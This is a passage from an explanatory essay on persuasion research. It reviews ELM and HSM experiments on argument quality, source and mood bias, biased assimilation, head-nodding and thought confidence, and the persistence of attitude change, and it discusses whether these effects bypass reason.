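Here p(claim | data) is how probable the claim is if the data are correct. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader is 95 per cent sure that grades really rose. She thinks it 90 per cent likely that the exam raises grades if the figures are right, and 40 per cent likely if they are wrong. Her confidence in the claim should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 88 per cent. Now she reads that tutorials replaced all the lectures. She still trusts the figures, but they are now much weaker evidence about the exam, so she lowers the 90 per cent to 50, and her confidence in the claim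 should drop to about 50 per cent. Areni does not assume that real readers are this consistent, but a reader who took the tutorials into account ought to become noticeably less sure.

The Nijmegen students showed no sign of this. Those who read the weak version were no less favourable to the exam than those who read the strong version, and it made no difference whether the exam would affect them. After reading, they had also spent about three minutes listing their thoughts on the subject. Those who read the flawed evidence listed no fewer favourable thoughts and no more unfavourable ones. Only two of the students' 302 thoughts were about the flaws.

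Sixty students are too few to settle the matter. Each version had fifteen readers, so the comparison among the involved students was between two groups of fifteen. An experiment of this size would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four, though it would probably catch one as large as the difference in Missouri, which was about 1.1 points on a similar scale. So it is fair to conclude that these flaws mattered much less to the Nijmegen students than pretested strength had mattered to the Missouri students, but not that they did not matter at all. The involved students were also only slightly more involved than the others, and that difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

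The thought count is better evidence, but it also has limits. Half of the students read texts without the added flaws and so had no such flaws to report, which makes the relevant number two thoughts from thirty readers. The instructions asked for thoughts on the subject of the message, which may have led people to write about the exam and not about the evidence. The students were still paying attention, since the balance of their favourable and unfavourable thoughts predicted their attitudes fairly well (r = 0.59), and those who would have to take the exam had fewer favourable thoughts about it. Some of them rated it as sensible and good but also as unwanted and unpleasant. They seem to have thought about whether they would like the exam and to have accepted the evidence for its benefits without question.

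A defender of the ELM could answer that this result does not count against the model, because the flawed arguments prompted thoughts as favourable as the sound ones did and so were not weak by the model's definition. That answer is consistent, and O'Keefe predicted that defenders would give it. But anyone who gives it has to accept that an argument with a serious flaw counts as strong as long as readers overlook the flaw. Pretested strength then differs from normative quality in at least some cases.

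*Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports a follow-up experiment in which Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied likelihood and desirability separately. Texts that described more desirable consequences were more persuasive, but texts with better evidence that the consequences would follow were not. Involvement again made no difference to either effect. This is a problem for the ELM, which predicts that involved people react more to the quality of the arguments, however quality is defined.

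The problem extends beyond the exam arguments. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined weak arguments from published persuasion studies. Some promised smaller benefits than the strong arguments did. Others named consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, and some named undesirable consequences, which are reasons to oppose the proposal. Careful readers who reject a proposal after reading such arguments have understood them, but this doesn't show whether they would have noticed bad evidence for something they wanted.

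### What untrained readers can do when asked

Ordinary people seem able to judge evidence. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012) gave 235 people without training in argumentation thirty claims, each with a supporting argument that either met or violated a standard for its type. Acceptance of the claims varied with most, but not all, of these violations, and the researchers judged that people had done fairly well.

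For *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) interviewed 108 people, asking them to imagine that they were applying for a job as a minister's speechwriter and had to tell strong arguments from weak ones. All 24 people who judged appeals to authority considered whether the source was an expert, and 22 considered whether it was trustworthy. One participant dismissed famous footballers' support for nuclear energy because they were known for football. Of the 20 who judged causal arguments, 19 asked whether the cause was enough to produce the effect. One of them thought it "complete nonsense" that investing in youth theatre would lead to a sustainable future.

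These people clearly had the standards that the Nijmegen students seemed not to use. The difference may lie in the task. Schellens and colleagues asked people to judge the quality of the arguments, not whether they accepted the claim. In the 2012 experiment, each claim came with a single argument, which probably made a flaw easier to see than in the middle of a longer text. Someone who is able to ask whether tutorials explain a rise in grades may still not ask it when reading about an exam she may have to take.

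Even in the interviews, people sometimes argued about whether a measure was desirable when the task was about how likely its effects were. Only six of the twenty people who worked on causal arguments made up both a strong and a weak one. When they tried to write a weak argument that a measure would have some good effect, they often named a bad effect instead. People who had to support such a claim with examples mostly listed other advantages and disadvantages of the measure. Schellens and colleagues also mention an earlier test in which the argumentation researcher Garssen collected secondary-school pupils' critical comments on arguments. About 32 per cent of the comments on analogies raised a point specific to that type of argument, compared with about 11 per cent for causal arguments and 6 per cent for a group that includes appeals to authority and to examples.

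Schellens and colleagues report in a summary of their group's experiments that people were less likely to accept a claim when the source was untrustworthy, the examples were too few, or the cause was insufficient. A lack of expertise or doubts about whether a measure would work did not always have this effect, possibly because the experimenters had made those flaws too subtle. The 2002 study also used an untrustworthy source and a single example, but found no effect. The evidence is therefore mixed, and it would take a large experiment with readers who are involved but not told to judge the arguments to show how often people apply these standards unprompted.

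### When a picture counts as an argument

The arguments so far have all been statements with evidence, but under the ELM an argument is anything a person finds relevant to the merits of a position, including the mountain scenery that the teenage smoker studies in the cigarette advertisement. Petty and Cacioppo expect the scenery to prompt many favourable thoughts in him, change his attitude for a long time and affect his behaviour, all of which are marks of the central route.

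Petty and Cacioppo support this with an experiment by Snyder and DeBono, who showed people advertisements for an Irish mocha mint coffee and other products. In the coffee advertisement, a man and a woman smiled at each other in a candlelit room. One version promised a cosy evening, and the other described a blend of coffee, chocolate and mint. People who care a lot about the impression they make on others ("high self-monitors") were willing to pay more for products when the advertisements appealed to image. People who care less about this were willing to pay more when the advertisements described the product itself. Snyder and DeBono held that both groups were on the central route, and Petty and Cacioppo agree, because both were judging the product by what mattered to them. Feelings can also be central to a product's merits for some people.

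It makes sense to define arguments this way, because what counts as a reason to buy something depends partly on what the buyer wants. Someone who wants a romantic evening has more use for candlelight than for a list of flavours, while another buyer may prefer the list, and both can be thinking about the coffee. But the definition covers whatever a person takes to be relevant, whether or not it is. A picture of a candlelit couple may make the coffee seem right for a romantic evening without giving any evidence that it will produce one. A buyer who wants romance from coffee and dwells on the picture is still on the central route. Philosophers who ask whether her reason was engaged would also want to know whether she considered if the coffee could make the evening romantic.

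The third claim, that the strong arguments in the experiments are good reasons, is therefore true of the exam arguments mainly in comparison with the weak ones. The pretest does not guarantee it for any other set of arguments, and the Duke argument shows that even a strong argument can have a large gap. The listeners in Missouri may well have been reasoning, since a student who turns against an exam because it would make her anxious has a good reason. But she may be weighing the exam's effects while taking the speaker's word for what they are. If so, thinking hard about the message gives her little protection against a speaker who makes up the benefits.

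## The answering-machine experiment: careful thinking that is biased

A listener who takes a speaker's word for the benefits of an exam can still weigh those benefits herself, but her opinion of the speaker might affect how she weighs them. The Missouri experiment gave little sign of this, since the Carnegie name made almost no difference to students who expected to sit the exam. But their speeches were clearly strong or clearly weak, which left little room for the source to change how they interpreted the arguments. In 1989 Chaiken and her colleagues suggested that a cue can affect how people interpret a message as well as sway them directly. Researchers who use the HSM call this the bias hypothesis.

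Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, tested the hypothesis by asking people to judge a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. They told some participants that only a few people were taking part, that each answer would matter a lot, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told the others that they belonged to a large group, that individual opinions were unimportant, and that the machine would go on sale somewhere else.

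Everyone then read a favourable description of the machine, supposedly from either the product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports* or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The description contained strong arguments, weak arguments or an ambiguous mixture of the two. There were twelve conditions in all. Participants rated the machine and listed their thoughts about the description. The table gives the results as Chaiken and Ledgerwood report them.

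| Task | Message | Effect of the source | Effect of argument strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unimportant | Any | Direct | None |
| Important | Clear, at odds with the source | None | Through thoughts |
| Important | Clear, in line with the source | Direct | Through thoughts |
| Important | Ambiguous | Direct and through thoughts | Not varied |

When the quality of the arguments conflicted with the source (weak arguments from *Consumer Reports* or strong ones from Kmart), the careful readers relied on the arguments alone, much as the Missouri students had.

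The result in the last row matters most here. Because their task was important, people given an ambiguous description thought about it carefully, but their thoughts favoured the machine if they believed the text came from *Consumer Reports* and went against it if they believed it came from Kmart. So a cue can work by biasing careful thinking, and a reader who remembers studying the description closely can't conclude from that memory that the magazine's name didn't influence her.

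### Separating the two effects of the source

The claim that the source worked partly through people's thoughts rests on a path analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among its possible routes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that readers who saw the *Consumer Reports* name rated the machine 2 points higher on average than those who saw the Kmart name, and listed three more net favourable thoughts (favourable minus unfavourable). Suppose also that, among readers who saw the same name, each extra net favourable thought went with a rating 0.4 points higher. The thoughts would then account for 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points of the difference, and the other 0.8 would count as the direct effect of the name.

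This calculation assumes that the thoughts shaped the ratings. But people could have first formed a liking for the machine because of the magazine's name and then listed thoughts that suited it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood mention the rating before the thought listing, and if people did the tasks in that order, this is a real possibility. The statistics alone can't rule it out. Breckler (1990), who reviewed published uses of methods that build on path analysis, pointed out that a favoured model often has many alternatives that fit the data exactly as well.

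People with the unimportant task also rated the machine higher when they saw the *Consumer Reports* name, but their thoughts did not account for the difference. This is some evidence that people don't routinely make up thoughts to match their ratings, since otherwise this group's thoughts should have accounted for the difference too. But they may just not have bothered to justify a rating that didn't matter. A firmer test would be to change people's thoughts directly and see whether their attitudes followed. Spencer (2005), in *Establishing a causal chain*, argues more generally that experiments are often a better way to examine psychological processes than statistical analyses of this kind.

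Other studies have looked for the same kind of bias, with mixed results. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues (1998) that gave students no arguments, only a poll showing that 80 per cent of students either supported or opposed final-year exams. When the exams would affect them, students' thoughts tended to agree with the poll, and these thoughts influenced their attitudes. When the exams were ten years away, the poll affected their attitudes directly. But *The biasing role of message trustworthiness expectancies*, a survey experiment with 609 people on conflicting health information, found no evidence of the biased processing that the HSM predicts. It found cautious support for the broader idea that expectations about a message's trustworthiness affect how people interpret contradictory information.

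### How the two models explain the bias

According to the HSM, the bias arises because a trusted source leads readers to expect good arguments. That expectation can determine how they interpret an ambiguous sentence, but a clearly weak argument isn't open to a favorable interpretation.

Chaiken and her colleagues later added motives that can bias thinking without any influence from the source. People may want to defend an opinion that is part of who they are, or to hold one that others will accept. Someone with a cherished position may remember that "experts know best" when an expert agrees with her, but if the expert disagrees, she may remember that outsiders can't be trusted. With enough time and motivation she will also study the arguments, but dwell on those that support her side. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, people in this state usually believe they are being open-minded.

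The ELM's fourth and fifth postulates also distinguish even-handed from biased thinking, which Petty and Cacioppo call relatively objective and relatively biased elaboration. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* defines objective motivation as trying to find the truth, whatever it turns out to be, and objective ability as having the knowledge and opportunity to consider the arguments impartially. Petty and Cacioppo's example of objective motivation is a couple choosing their first mortgage, who want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents are likely to be biased, because one answer is threatening. Knowledge can also bias thinking, since someone who knows mostly facts on one side will find it easier to answer arguments from the other. Petty and Cacioppo expect purely objective or purely biased thinking to be rare.

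The distinction can be tested, because objective scrutiny should widen the gap between people's reactions to strong and weak arguments, while bias should shift both reactions in the same direction. Johnson and Eagly's figures for issues that touch people's values partly fit the pattern expected from bias, since more involved people were less persuaded by both strong and weak arguments.

In the ELM, both objective and biased elaboration belong to the central route. A person takes this route when she relates the arguments to what she knows about the issue, whether or not she does so fairly. Petty and Cacioppo's warning that a diligent thinker need not be logical therefore covers bias as well as occasional mistakes. They add that even an objective thinker only attempts to reach the truth.

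Both models can therefore account for the bias in the answering-machine experiment. The source's direct effect on careful readers fits the HSM slightly better, since in that model a heuristic can add to the effect of careful thought. But defenders of the ELM can say that careful readers used the magazine's name as one more argument. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) lists serving as evidence among the several roles that the current ELM gives to sources.

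### Mood

A good mood is a clearer case of bias than a magazine's reputation, because the reputation has some bearing on an answering machine's quality and a mood usually has none. Petty, Schumann, Richman and Strathman (1993) studied how a good mood affects people who are thinking more or less hard. In one of their experiments, students saw an advertisement for a pen during a television programme that put them in a pleasant or neutral mood. The researchers told some students that they could later choose a free pen, to make them pay closer attention.

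The good mood made attitudes more favourable in both groups, by different means. As Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, summarise the work, people who were thinking little let their mood affect their attitudes directly. People who were thinking hard had more positive thoughts about the message, and their attitudes followed from those thoughts. (At moderate levels of thinking, a good mood can instead make people process the message less.)

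Thinking more can remove a mood's direct influence on an opinion, but the mood can still affect the opinion by changing which thoughts come to mind. This changes how to read the distraction experiments, in which mood mattered less once people had time to think. The student choosing a pen may list relevant points about how it writes, but if the television programme made the good points come to mind more easily than the bad ones, her opinion of the pen still depends partly on the programme.

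In *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), students in a happy or sad mood read a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students' attitudes more than the happy students', and biased the sad students' thoughts about the message. This resembles the answering-machine result, with sadness in place of an important task. It also fits a common finding that sad people examine messages more closely than happy people do.

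### Prior beliefs

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on prior belief in 1979. They chose 48 undergraduates, half in favour of capital punishment and half against, and showed each of them two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One design compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which design went with which finding, so each design supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others.

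Both groups judged the study that agreed with them to be better done and more convincing, and found many faults in the other, a pattern called biased assimilation. The students had thought about the arguments, and many of their objections were ones a good methodologist would raise, but they raised them selectively. Lord and his colleagues also reported that the two groups ended up further apart than they had begun, though both had read the same mixed evidence.

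Later researchers have repeatedly found that people are harder on unwelcome evidence. According to *Biased Systematic Processing* (2016), studies have found that even politically sophisticated citizens tend to look for evidence that confirms their views and to be critical of arguments against them. The claim that mixed evidence drives people apart has held up less well. In the original experiment, the students rated their own change of opinion, and all of them read both studies, so there was no comparison group that saw different evidence. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned people to different evidence on capital punishment, gun control and the minimum wage. On average, people moved in the direction of the evidence they received, including those who had started out on the other side, so people can apparently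 criticize a study and still learn from it.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that even the selective criticism may be partly reasonable. Someone who looks hard for flaws in an unwelcome study often finds real ones, and she should then trust the study less. Her conclusion may be a fair response to everything she now knows. Her mistake, if she made one, was not searching the welcome study just as hard.

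### When a tilt is reasonable

A similar defence applies to readers of the ambiguous description. Suppose it had said that the XT-100 has fewer buttons than other machines. In a magazine that tests products, this suggests that the machine is easy to use, but in a shop's pamphlet it may be a polite way of saying that some features are missing. A reader who interprets the sentence differently in the two cases is using what she knows about why people write such things.

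Collins and colleagues argue that source and content should inform each other in this way. They treat reasoning as updating probabilities, so a reliable source makes a claim more believable, and an unexpected claim makes its source seem less reliable. In their experiments, people adjusted their beliefs about both the claim and the source. A careful reader who meets weak arguments under the *Consumer Reports* name might sensibly lower her opinion of whoever wrote them, which could help explain why the name had no effect in that condition. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* reports that argument quality affected attitudes partly by changing how expert the source seemed, which fits this explanation.

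The path analysis can't tell a sensible reading from a biased one, because both would make thoughts more favourable when the source is credible. One way to separate them would be to correct the source afterwards. Researchers could let people read the ambiguous text as the work of *Consumer Reports*, then tell them convincingly that it came from the Kmart pamphlet. Readers who had only been updating should go back over the ambiguous points and end up with the same opinion as people who had known about the pamphlet all along. If they still liked the machine more, the magazine's name would have left a bias behind. (The comparison would need care, since learning about a source after reading can also change people's confidence in their own thoughts.)

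Darke and colleagues varied the cue's value as evidence by basing their poll on either ten students or a thousand. Students whom the exams would affect were more persuaded by the large poll than by the small one. Those with nothing at stake were persuaded regardless of its size. This suggests that the careful students used the poll more sensibly than the others did, even though it had biased their thoughts.

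A third test would use a question on which the source is no evidence, such as whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. An expert's name can be a reason to believe the premises, but it can't make an invalid argument valid. It would be bias if the name led careful people to judge invalid arguments valid. The psychologist Matúš Grežo found signs that formal deductive reasoning may be protected from the influence of authority in a way that informal reasoning is not. That protection would rarely apply to advertisements or political speeches, because few of them are formal deductive arguments.

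These results count against the first claim, that careful processing is reasoning, if reasoning means deciding on the merits of the arguments. The mood experiments are the clearest counterexample, because watching a television programme gives no one a reason to prefer a pen. The answering-machine experiment is weaker evidence, since its readers may have been interpreting an unclear text sensibly. But in both cases people considered points about the product and formed opinions from them, so it would be odd to say that the influence bypassed their reason. Raz's looser description of manipulation, as something that perverts the way a person reaches decisions, better fits deliberate use of these effects. For example, a seller can make vague claims under a trusted name, so that the most careful readers work out the favourable interpretation themselves.

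## The head-nodding experiments: confidence in one's own thoughts

A television programme or a magazine's name can change which thoughts a careful reader has about a product. Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty looked for influences on how much people trust the thoughts they already have. In the best known of the experiments they published in 2003, students believed they were testing headphones. The researchers asked some of them to nod while listening and others to shake their heads. They all heard an editorial that gave either strong or weak arguments for making students carry identity cards on campus. The students then gave their opinion of the cards.

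Gary Wells and Petty had already studied nodding and persuasion in 1980. Simpson (2009) reports in *The Influence of Juror Nodding on Perceptions of Expert Witness Testimony* that people in both studies nodded about once a second. In *Embodied Persuasion*, Briñol and Petty describe two explanations from earlier research for why nodding made people more favourable. Nodding might make their thoughts more favourable, or it might work as a simple cue that carries a pleasant feeling. Either way, nodders should agree more with any message they hear.

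The students who nodded agreed more than those who shook their heads when the arguments were strong, but less when the arguments were weak. Briñol and Petty explain both results by the students' confidence in their own thoughts. When other people nod at us, we become surer of what we are saying, and our own nodding might likewise make us surer of what we are thinking. A student who hears a weak case for identity cards mostly thinks of objections, and if nodding makes her surer of them, she will oppose the cards more firmly.

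The table sets out what each explanation predicts for nodders, compared with people who shake their heads.

| What nodding might do | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act as a pleasant cue | More agreement | More agreement |
| Tilt thoughts in favour | More agreement | More agreement |
| Increase scrutiny | More agreement | Less agreement |
| Increase confidence in one's thoughts | More agreement | Less agreement |

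The accounts in the first two rows can't fully explain the results, but greater scrutiny and greater confidence fit the results equally well. To choose between those two, researchers need evidence about the thoughts themselves.

### How a thought gets its weight

Petty, Briñol and Zakary Tormala had proposed the underlying idea, the self-validation hypothesis, in 2002. It divides the path from message to attitude into steps:

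1. A thought about the issue arises, such as "these cards would make the campus safer" or "nobody would ever check them".
2. The person feels more or less sure that the thought is right.
3. The surer she feels, the more the thought counts towards her attitude.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how this produces the crossover. Suppose the strong editorial prompts four favourable thoughts and one unfavourable one, for a net score of +3, and the weak editorial prompts the reverse, for a net score of −3. If nodders give each thought a weight of 0.8, their attitudes come out at +2.4 and −2.4. If head-shakers give each thought a weight of 0.4, theirs come out at +1.2 and −1.2. Although both groups had the same thoughts, the nodders like the cards more than the head-shakers do after the strong editorial and less after the weak one.

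Petty, Briñol and Tormala tested the hypothesis in four studies. In some they asked people how confident they were in their thoughts, and in others they changed that confidence, for instance by having people recall times when they had felt sure or unsure of their thinking. More confidence meant more persuasion when people's thoughts were mostly favourable, and less when they were mostly unfavourable. Thoughts also predicted attitudes better among people who were more confident in them.

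The effect depends on high elaboration. Someone who has hardly thought about identity cards has few thoughts to be confident in, and is unlikely to have the motivation or attention to consider whether they are right. Nodding might still act as a pleasant cue that makes her a little more agreeable to whatever she hears. So nodding could help a weak case with an inattentive audience but harm it with an attentive one.

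### Confidence or scrutiny?

The students moved their heads while they were listening, which leaves room for the movement to have affected how closely they followed the editorial. Perhaps nodding comes easily and shaking one's head is a distraction. Macmillan's *Nod If You Agree*, a textbook figure based on the 2003 data, adds to this worry. According to its caption, the strength of the arguments made no difference to the students who shook their heads. In the sum above, their weight would have to fall almost to zero to remove the difference altogether. The group may have been too small to show a modest difference, or shaking may have interfered with thinking as well as with confidence. (A comparison of nodders with head-shakers also can't show whether nodding raised confidence or shaking lowered it.)

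A better test changes people's confidence only after they have finished thinking. Briñol, Petty and Barden (2007), in *Happiness Versus Sadness as a Determinant of Thought Confidence in Persuasion*, used emotion to do this. People read a strong or a weak message, wrote down their thoughts, and were then made to feel happy or sad. The happy people reported more confidence in their thoughts than the sad people did, and the strength of the arguments had a larger effect on their attitudes. The emotion could not have changed the thoughts, because they were already on paper. In the pen experiment, the good mood came earlier and biased the thoughts themselves, so the same feeling can affect persuasion differently depending on when people feel it.

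In another of the 2003 experiments, Briñol and Petty asked people to write down either their best or their worst qualities, using either their usual hand or the other one. What people wrote affected their self-esteem more when they used their usual hand. Compared with those who used the other hand, they thought better of themselves after listing good qualities and worse after listing bad ones. Because the instructions determined which qualities people listed, the hand they used could not have turned favourable thoughts into unfavourable ones. But using the other hand may have done more than lower confidence, since writing that way is slow and takes attention away from the qualities themselves.

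If confidence works this way, the gap between reactions to strong and weak arguments is a less direct measure of scrutiny than researchers assumed in the exam experiments. Two people can scrutinise an editorial equally closely and still show different gaps because only one of them trusts her conclusions. A small gap might come from a listener who stopped thinking after hearing the word "Princeton", or from one who thought of the objections but doubted them. Researchers can tell these two apart by asking people to list their thoughts and rate how sure they are of them.

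### The later theory and the independent evidence

*Self-validation theory* (Briñol and Petty, 2021) expanded the hypothesis into a theory with six postulates. Its core is that the more valid a thought seems to the person who has it, the more it affects their judgement and action, whether or not it is accurate. *Self-Validation Theory* (Briñol, Petty and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond attitudes to messages and includes goals, beliefs and people's sense of who they are among the thoughts that confidence strengthens. Greater confidence can therefore improve performance or damage it. For example, an athlete who is sure that she will fail may do worse than one who only suspects it.

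This breadth is a strength if the predictions hold up, because one mechanism would explain results that otherwise look unrelated. It also gives researchers some freedom to explain results after seeing them. Happiness can serve as a cue, change how much people think, bias their thoughts or validate them, so a result that does not fit one of these roles may fit another. The theory is easiest to test when researchers specify beforehand how much people will be thinking and when the feeling will occur.

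Much of the evidence comes from the people who proposed the theory. Briñol and Petty co-wrote *The effects of Overt Head Movements* (Horcajo, Higuero and colleagues, 2019), which studied whether nodding alters the effect of positive and negative self-talk on performance in sport. Outside that group, Simpson's dissertation at the University of Alabama examined nodding jurors and expert witnesses. Douglas, in *The Effects of Head Motion on Mood, Life Satisfaction, and Future Expectations*, a student project at the College of Wooster, studied whether nodding changes how people see their own lives. Neither project studied the identity card question or directly repeated the headphone experiment.

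In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023), an independent group at Iowa State University, tested a related idea. They recruited 241 students who favoured drug testing for people on welfare and gave them three arguments against it. Half expected the strongest arguments against testing and half expected the weakest, but all read the same three. After the students wrote down their thoughts, a computer ran a fake eight-second analysis and gave everyone nine out of ten, either for refuting the message or for supporting their own opinion. The table shows how certain they were of their attitude afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 9.

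| What the computer praised | Told the arguments were weak | Told the arguments were strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuting the message | 6.12 | 7.00 |
| Supporting one's own opinion | 6.66 | 6.53 |

Students who believed they had refuted the strongest arguments were the most certain. Their thoughts were no more hostile to the message than other students' thoughts, and thoughts across the whole sample were only slightly unfavorable, so the nine out of ten was largely undeserved. A second experiment, with 287 people and another topic, gave the same result and a similar pattern in people's intentions.

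This supports the general claim that what people believe about their own thoughts has effects beyond the thoughts themselves. It supports the last step of self-validation less strongly, because the 2002 hypothesis is that confidence in thoughts changes the attitude itself, and Blankenship and colleagues measured certainty about an attitude. In their first experiment, the label on the arguments had no reliable effect on attitudes.

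Ebersole and his colleagues found a small need-for-cognition effect, which is also an interaction with argument strength, and its size is a reason for caution about nodding. An experiment needs a little over 300 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an interaction that small. Nodding may have a larger effect, but a preregistered repeat, in which the researchers commit to their predictions and analysis beforehand, should include at least that many people. The case for confidence as a step between thought and attitude doesn't depend on nodding alone, since the 2002 and 2007 experiments changed confidence by other means.

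### When confidence is evidence

It is often sensible to give more weight to thoughts one is sure of. Suppose the tax lawyer whom the careful reader consulted about the treasury secretary's reform is right nine times in ten when she is sure of an objection, and six times in ten when she is unsure. Her confidence is therefore evidence that the objection is right. She may not be able to say where that confidence comes from, because years of similar cases can give someone a reliable sense that a clause will cause trouble before she can explain why.

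A reader who knows nothing about tax may be right six times in ten whether she feels sure or not. Her confidence then doesn't indicate whether she is right, and she should give her objections the same weight however sure she feels. So knowledge of a topic can improve a person's thoughts and also make her confidence a better guide to which of them to trust.

Confidence produced by nodding on instruction is not evidence that a person's thoughts are sound. The researchers decided who would nod, so the nodders' objections to identity cards were no better on average than the head-shakers'. Outside the laboratory, a nod usually comes from agreement, and someone who notices herself nodding learns at most that she already agrees. In the headphone test, the nodding came first and the confidence followed. An expert would have no special protection from this effect, because her well-founded confidence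 and the extra confidence from nodding might feel exactly alike.

By contrast, the Iowa students seem to have drawn a fairly sensible conclusion from the computer's false feedback. If they really had refuted the best arguments on the other side, they would have had a good reason to be more certain. Refuting the weakest arguments would have given them much less reason, and they were indeed less certain when told they had done that.

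### Bypassed at one step, or reasoning gone wrong?

The nodding student does most of what the central route requires. She listens to the arguments, thinks of points for and against the cards, and forms an attitude from those points. But how firmly she supports or opposes the cards depends partly on her nodding, which has nothing to do with them.

On one reading, the movement partly bypasses her reason, at the step that determines how much confidence she has in her thoughts. She never considers whether nodding is a reason to trust an objection, and if asked, she would surely say it isn't. The students knew they were nodding, but they didn't notice its influence on them. UPI's news report on the study, *Nodding may influence your own thoughts* (2003), describes the movements as working without people being aware of what is happening. That fits the view of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that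 manipulation is hidden influence.

On the other reading, she reasons throughout but makes a mistake. She feels confident, takes that as a sign that her thoughts are sound, and relies on them, which is usually reasonable. Someone who dresses for the cold because a broken thermometer reads zero is still reasoning, and a person who trusts a misleading feeling may be doing much the same.

Researchers could help to decide between them by telling people, after the editorial, that nodding tends to make listeners feel surer of whatever they are thinking. If the nodders then gave their thoughts less weight, they had probably been treating the feeling as evidence, which is the second reading. If they accepted the explanation but their attitudes did not change, it would look more as though the nodding had bypassed their judgement. Even then, a defender of the second reading could say that people often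 fail to undo a mistake after someone has pointed it out.

The first reading seems to fit nodding better, because the student has no reason, even a false one, for her extra confidence. The second seems to fit the Iowa students better, because they had a false reason and used it sensibly. Both groups had thought about the arguments, so elaboration alone can't distinguish the two cases. To apply the idea of bypassing here, philosophers would have to examine each step in forming an attitude, including how a person decides how far to trust her own thoughts.

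The nod is also hard to treat as a threat to reason because it made students respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. If the strong arguments really were better, an irrelevant movement brought the nodding students' attitudes closer to the merits. The students who shook their heads would then have given too little weight to their own good objections. A persuader with a poor case would therefore want a thoughtful audience to doubt itself. Without answering any objections, he could ask his listeners, just before they decided, to remember the last time they were sure of something and turned out to be wrong.

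## Follow-up experiments: how long cue-based persuasion lasts

The students who nodded gave their opinion of identity cards soon after hearing about them, and nearly all the experiments so far stopped at that point. The ELM's seventh postulate is about what happens afterwards, namely that changes made through the central route last longer, resist attack better and guide behaviour more. The claim that lasting change is a sign of reasoning depends on this postulate.

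In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo explain the prediction mainly by how thinking affects memory. A student who weighs the case for a final exam draws on what she already knows about exams repeatedly, once to judge the claim about test scores and again to judge the claim about teaching. Each use makes that knowledge easier to retrieve and links its parts more closely. When someone asks for her opinion weeks later, she recalls her attitude along with the reasons for it, which she can use to answer an opponent. A student who follows a cue may draw on her knowledge of exams only once, to register that someone impressive is in favour, or not at all if she asks herself only whether the speaker is credible.

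They add a second explanation based on confidence. Someone may trust her conclusion more because she remembers thinking hard about the issue, and people tend to keep and act on attitudes they trust. Neither explanation depends on whether the thinking was good.

### A telephone call ten days later

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) included an early test of how long cue-based persuasion lasts. In the first experiment, students read an interview in which an administrator praised or disparaged undergraduates before arguing for a change. About ten days later, an experimenter phoned the students, claiming to be running a campus opinion survey. The experimenter did not know which version each student had read. Two of the statements in the survey matched the positions in the interviews. Of the 207 students who took part, Chaiken dropped a few who had become suspicious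 and thirteen who did not complete the survey, which left 183.

The table shows how many points students had moved towards the administrator's position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about a different topic. The last column is the later change divided by the first.

| Students and speaker | At first | After ten days | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected to discuss the issue, likeable speaker | 2.48 | 2.78 | 112% |
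| Expected to discuss the issue, unlikeable speaker | 1.88 | 1.54 | 82% |
| Did not expect to, likeable speaker | 2.59 | 1.65 | 64% |
| Did not expect to, unlikeable speaker | 1.18 | 1.00 | 85% |

Only the fall in the third row was statistically significant. Those students, who had responded mainly to the speaker's likeability, lost 0.94 of their 2.59 points, or 36 per cent. The students in the first row had started at almost the same level and lost nothing.

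The first and third rows are worth comparing because their initial changes were nearly equal. Suppose one group moves four points and drops back to two, while another moves two points and drops back to one. The first group has lost more points and also has more left, yet both have lost half. A large initial change is also more likely to be partly due to luck, such as a few students being in an agreeable mood that day, and that part disappears by the second measurement whatever route the persuasion took. Petty and Cacioppo therefore restrict their prediction to people who have processed the same message and changed to the same degree.

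Chaiken's smaller groups show why the restriction matters. Among students who expected to discuss the issue, those who read six arguments from the unlikeable administrator moved furthest at first, by 3.28 points. Ten days later they had lost about a third of that change, falling to 2.15, which is nearly as large a share as the group that had relied on likeability lost. In the likeability group, students who had read six arguments kept 80 per cent of their change (3.16 to 2.53), while those who had read two kept only 35 per cent (1.98 to 0.70). So more arguments may have helped the change last even for people with little at stake. But each of these groups had only 20 to 26 students, so the differences could easily be chance.

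The percentages are also rough because students marked a 15-point scale in the laboratory but chose from five answers on the telephone, and Chaiken converted the telephone answers to match the laboratory scale. A flaw in the conversion would affect all the groups, so it couldn't easily explain why one fell and another didn't, but it could make the 36 per cent too high or too low. Almost two thirds of the change in the third row was still there after ten days, so a persuader who had relied on being likeable would have kept most of what he had gained, at least for that long.

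### Making the groups start level

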